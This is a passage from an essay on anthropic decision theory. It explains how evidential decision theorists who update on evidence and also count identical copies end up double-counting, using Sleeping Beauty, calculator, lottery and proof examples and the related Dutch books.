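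The same error appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where there is no calculator. Experimenters toss a fair coin while Beauty sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. So-called thirders think that, on waking, she should give heads a probability of 1/3. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) has an example in which she chooses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 per awakening if it landed tails. Before the toss, always choosing Left is worth 2.5 on average, and always choosing Right is worth 2. But a thirder who follows evidential decision theory calculates:

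Left: 1/3 × 5 = 5/3
Right: 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3

She chooses Right and does worse because she counts the second awakening twice. She counts it once in the 2/3 and again when she doubles the payoff, since she expects to choose the same way both times. Either adjustment would be fine by itself.

### A defence of counting twice

One commenter on Christiano's post thought the agent should take the bet. The number of copies who bet is a genuine effect of the decision, the commenter argued, so what looks like a superfluous second update is an essential step. The commenter compared two versions of the bet, with stakes of $10 to win and $1,000 to lose. For 1,000 copies, the totals are:

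| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy bets on whatever its own display shows | $9,900 − $10,000 = −$100 | $9,900 − $10,000 = −$100 |
| Only copies who see "true" bet | $9,900 | −$10,000 |

In the first version, ten copies lose whether X is true or false, and betting is a mistake. In the second, the ten copies with faulty calculators don't bet if X is true, so nobody loses in that case. The commenter called this a real improvement, since a copy in a universe where X is true no longer risks anything.

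Another commenter agreed with this reasoning but said the whole problem came from leaving out the copies who see "false". If you start at 50%, those copies are in a position just like yours. Someone who cares about all the copies, and can easily predict what they will do, should include them too. The total is then −$100 whether X is true or false, so the decision no longer depends on how likely you think X is, and updating can't make it worse.

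The defence is right about the size of the gains and losses, but that doesn't justify the weights. If each column has a weight of 50%, the second row of the table averages −$50, so betting whenever you see "true" loses money. It makes money only if the first column's weight is above about 50.3%, and updating on the display raises that weight to 99%. The risk that the commenter thought had gone is all in the second column, where the bettors lose $10,000 in total.

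DiGiovanni (2024) gives a fuller defence in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, accepting that the policy loses on average but denying that this makes the individual bet a mistake. On this view, you should commit to refusing if you can do so before seeing any display, but if you never had that chance, you have to start from what you now believe. You think X is very probably true and that, if it is, your choice settles what many other people do. DiGiovanni sees no reason to ignore either belief.

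DiGiovanni also objects to choosing beliefs to suit a theory of choice. The double count arises only if you follow evidential decision theory or something like it and also care about the other copies. A selfish person who sees "true" should update to 99% and refuse the bet at $1,000 to $1, because only their own expected loss of $9.01 matters to them. On Christiano's view, a generous person with the same calculator should leave X at 50%. It seems odd for your opinion of a mathematical statement to depend on how generous you are. Christiano could answer that both would bet at the same odds, and that he sees no purpose for the probability beyond betting. DiGiovanni thinks people also want beliefs in order to say how the world probably is.

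Refusing to update can also produce errors, as DiGiovanni shows with a case adapted from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. God tosses a coin in front of ten people. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Suppose you get a red jacket. If you don't update on this, and don't think your choice settles what the others do, the bet looks worth 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But before the toss, taking it was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to each person. The $2 figure leaves out the evidence from having a jacket, which is ten times as likely on tails as on heads. So not updating works only if your decision also determines everyone else's, and among humans it usually wouldn't.

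Philosophers can make the double count by mistake, and a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that it would probably also arise in AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. Suppose many identical copies each get a reward that reflects how well all of them did. Many copies have just bet when betting wins, but only a few have when it loses, so more copies learn to bet than learn to stop. The systems would therefore learn to take bets that lose money on average.

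Another argument against combining the two steps is a lottery. A ticket costs $10 and has a 1% chance of paying $100, and you want to give as much as possible to charity. You plan to buy a ticket and, if you win, to make 1,000 copies of yourself who remember only being about to decide whether to adopt this plan. Anyone who favours possibilities in proportion to how many people in them share their evidence should then think a win very likely:

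1,001 × 0.01 / (1,001 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) = 10.01/11 = 91%

The plan therefore looks worth $91 to the charity, while donating the money directly would be worth $10. This seems absurd, since making copies can't improve anyone's luck in a lottery that has already been drawn. The example is a stronger challenge to DiGiovanni's position than the calculator example, but the commenter who proposed it didn't think it could be adapted to mathematical reasoning.

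### The same trouble with a proof

The obvious repair is to update only on arguments, not on observations. This would let you leave X at 50% after reading the calculator but move to near certainty once you had proved it yourself. However, the same commenter showed that *EDT with updating double counts* raises a similar problem for proofs.

Suppose Y1 and Y2 are unrelated mathematical statements, each with a probability of 50%. Let X now be the statement that both are true, which has an initial probability of 25%. You prove Y1, which raises the probability of X to 50%. Elsewhere in the universe, as many copies of you tried to prove Y2 as tried to prove Y1. Assume that everyone who attempts a true statement proves it, and that nobody has time to attempt both. You can now bet on X, and you think the copies who proved Y2 will reason as you do.

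If X is true, both groups have found proofs, so both bet and win. If X is false, Y2 must be false, since you have proved Y1, and only your group bets and loses. There are twice as many bettors if X is true, so you accept odds of up to 2 to 1. But look at the four cases that were equally likely at the start:

| | Groups betting | Result at 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | each wins $1 |
| Only Y1 true | 1 | loses $2 |
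| Only Y2 true | 1 | loses $2 |
| Neither true | 0 | nothing |

Two groups win $1 and two lose $2, so the average loss is 50 cents. The fair odds are 1 to 1. The evidence was counted twice, even though no proof was mistaken and nobody consulted an instrument.

A bookmaker could exploit this. Before you start on your proof, you accept a bet that costs you $1 if X is true and pays $1.10 if your statement is true and X is false. After you find the proof, the bookmaker offers a second bet that pays $0.70 if X is true and costs $1.20 if it is false. You accept because you count the $0.70 twice. You are then certain to lose 30 cents if X is true and 10 cents if it is false. If your statement is false, you get nothing.

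This set of bets is almost the same as one in Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015), which uses coins and coloured rooms. Waking in a white room takes the place of proving Y1, and waking in a black room takes the place of proving Y2. Conitzer argues that evidential decision theorists accept the bets, and so lose money, whether or not they are thirders. The Dutch book works only if your choice is evidence about people whose information differs from yours but is "symmetric" with it.

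The commenter who gave the two statements thought the case against updating on proofs was somewhat weaker than the case against updating on displays, because the lottery has no equivalent for proofs and such situations are rarer than unreliable evidence about mathematics. The commenter also noted that, unlike in the calculator bet, you have to see yourself as linked to people who proved something else. Another commenter replied that only this link matters. If you think your choice determines only what the provers of Y1 do, you bet on X at the correct odds of 1 to 1. You could replace Y1 and Y2 with two unrelated physical quantities, and the proofs with two decisive experiments, and the numbers would stay the same.

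### Inside and outside the head

*Operationalizing FDT*, Vivek Hebbar's attempt to define a logical do-operator for functional decision theory, ran into the double-counting problem in 2026. Hebbar expected this because functional decision theory also credits one decision with what many agents do. A comment on Christiano's post made the general point that double counting is an argument against updating in every decision theory except causal decision theory, which needs to update to behave sensibly in ordinary cases.

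Hebbar saw no elegant solution and adopted the obvious fix. You never change your probabilities about physical or mathematical facts because of an observation, but you do change your probabilities for mathematical statements, at least to some extent, in response to logical arguments. In everyday life you would hardly notice the difference from updating on observations, because counting the cases where you would have made the same observation mostly leads to the same bets.

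The repair requires you to treat working something out in your head differently from reading the answer off a calculator, a boundary that Hebbar calls "arbitrary and ugly". If a calculator shows that X is true, your probability for X stays at 50% and the display matters only when you count copies. If you do the same calculation in your head, your probability for X may rise. It isn't clear how to treat a calculation on paper, where you write down an intermediate result and read it again a minute later.

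On lukstafi's view, observing and computing differ only in degree. If that is right, the boundary between them has no natural place, and anyone who had to draw one would be likely to make Hebbar's complaint. Burge could count a calculation as computing if you understand it and could have done it yourself, which would include some calculations done on a calculator. But his distinction concerns what justifies a belief, and the two unrelated statements show that a perfectly justified belief can still be counted twice.

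Abandoning the boundary is no easier. If you update on everything, you double-count again, but you can't avoid updating entirely either. As Nesov pointed out, at some level you have to carry out the reasoning, including counting the copies.

The location of the calculation seems to matter less than whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose you and your copies work out X in your heads, and each of you independently gets it wrong 1% of the time. Then 0.99N copies conclude "true" if X is true, and 0.01N do if it is false. Updating and then counting gives odds of 9,801 to 1, as with the calculators. Now suppose instead that all the copies use a calculator that always makes the same mistake on the same formula, and that it gives the wrong answer for 1% of formulas. When your display shows "true", everyone's does, so all N copies bet regardless of whether X is true. Counting them therefore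 doesn't change the odds, and you can safely update to 99%.

By this criterion, some mental calculations count as dangerous and some displays count as safe, roughly as you would expect from lukstafi's continuum. But it doesn't give Hebbar a clear rule, because a person's arithmetic mistakes come partly from habits that every copy would share and partly from momentary lapses that they would not.
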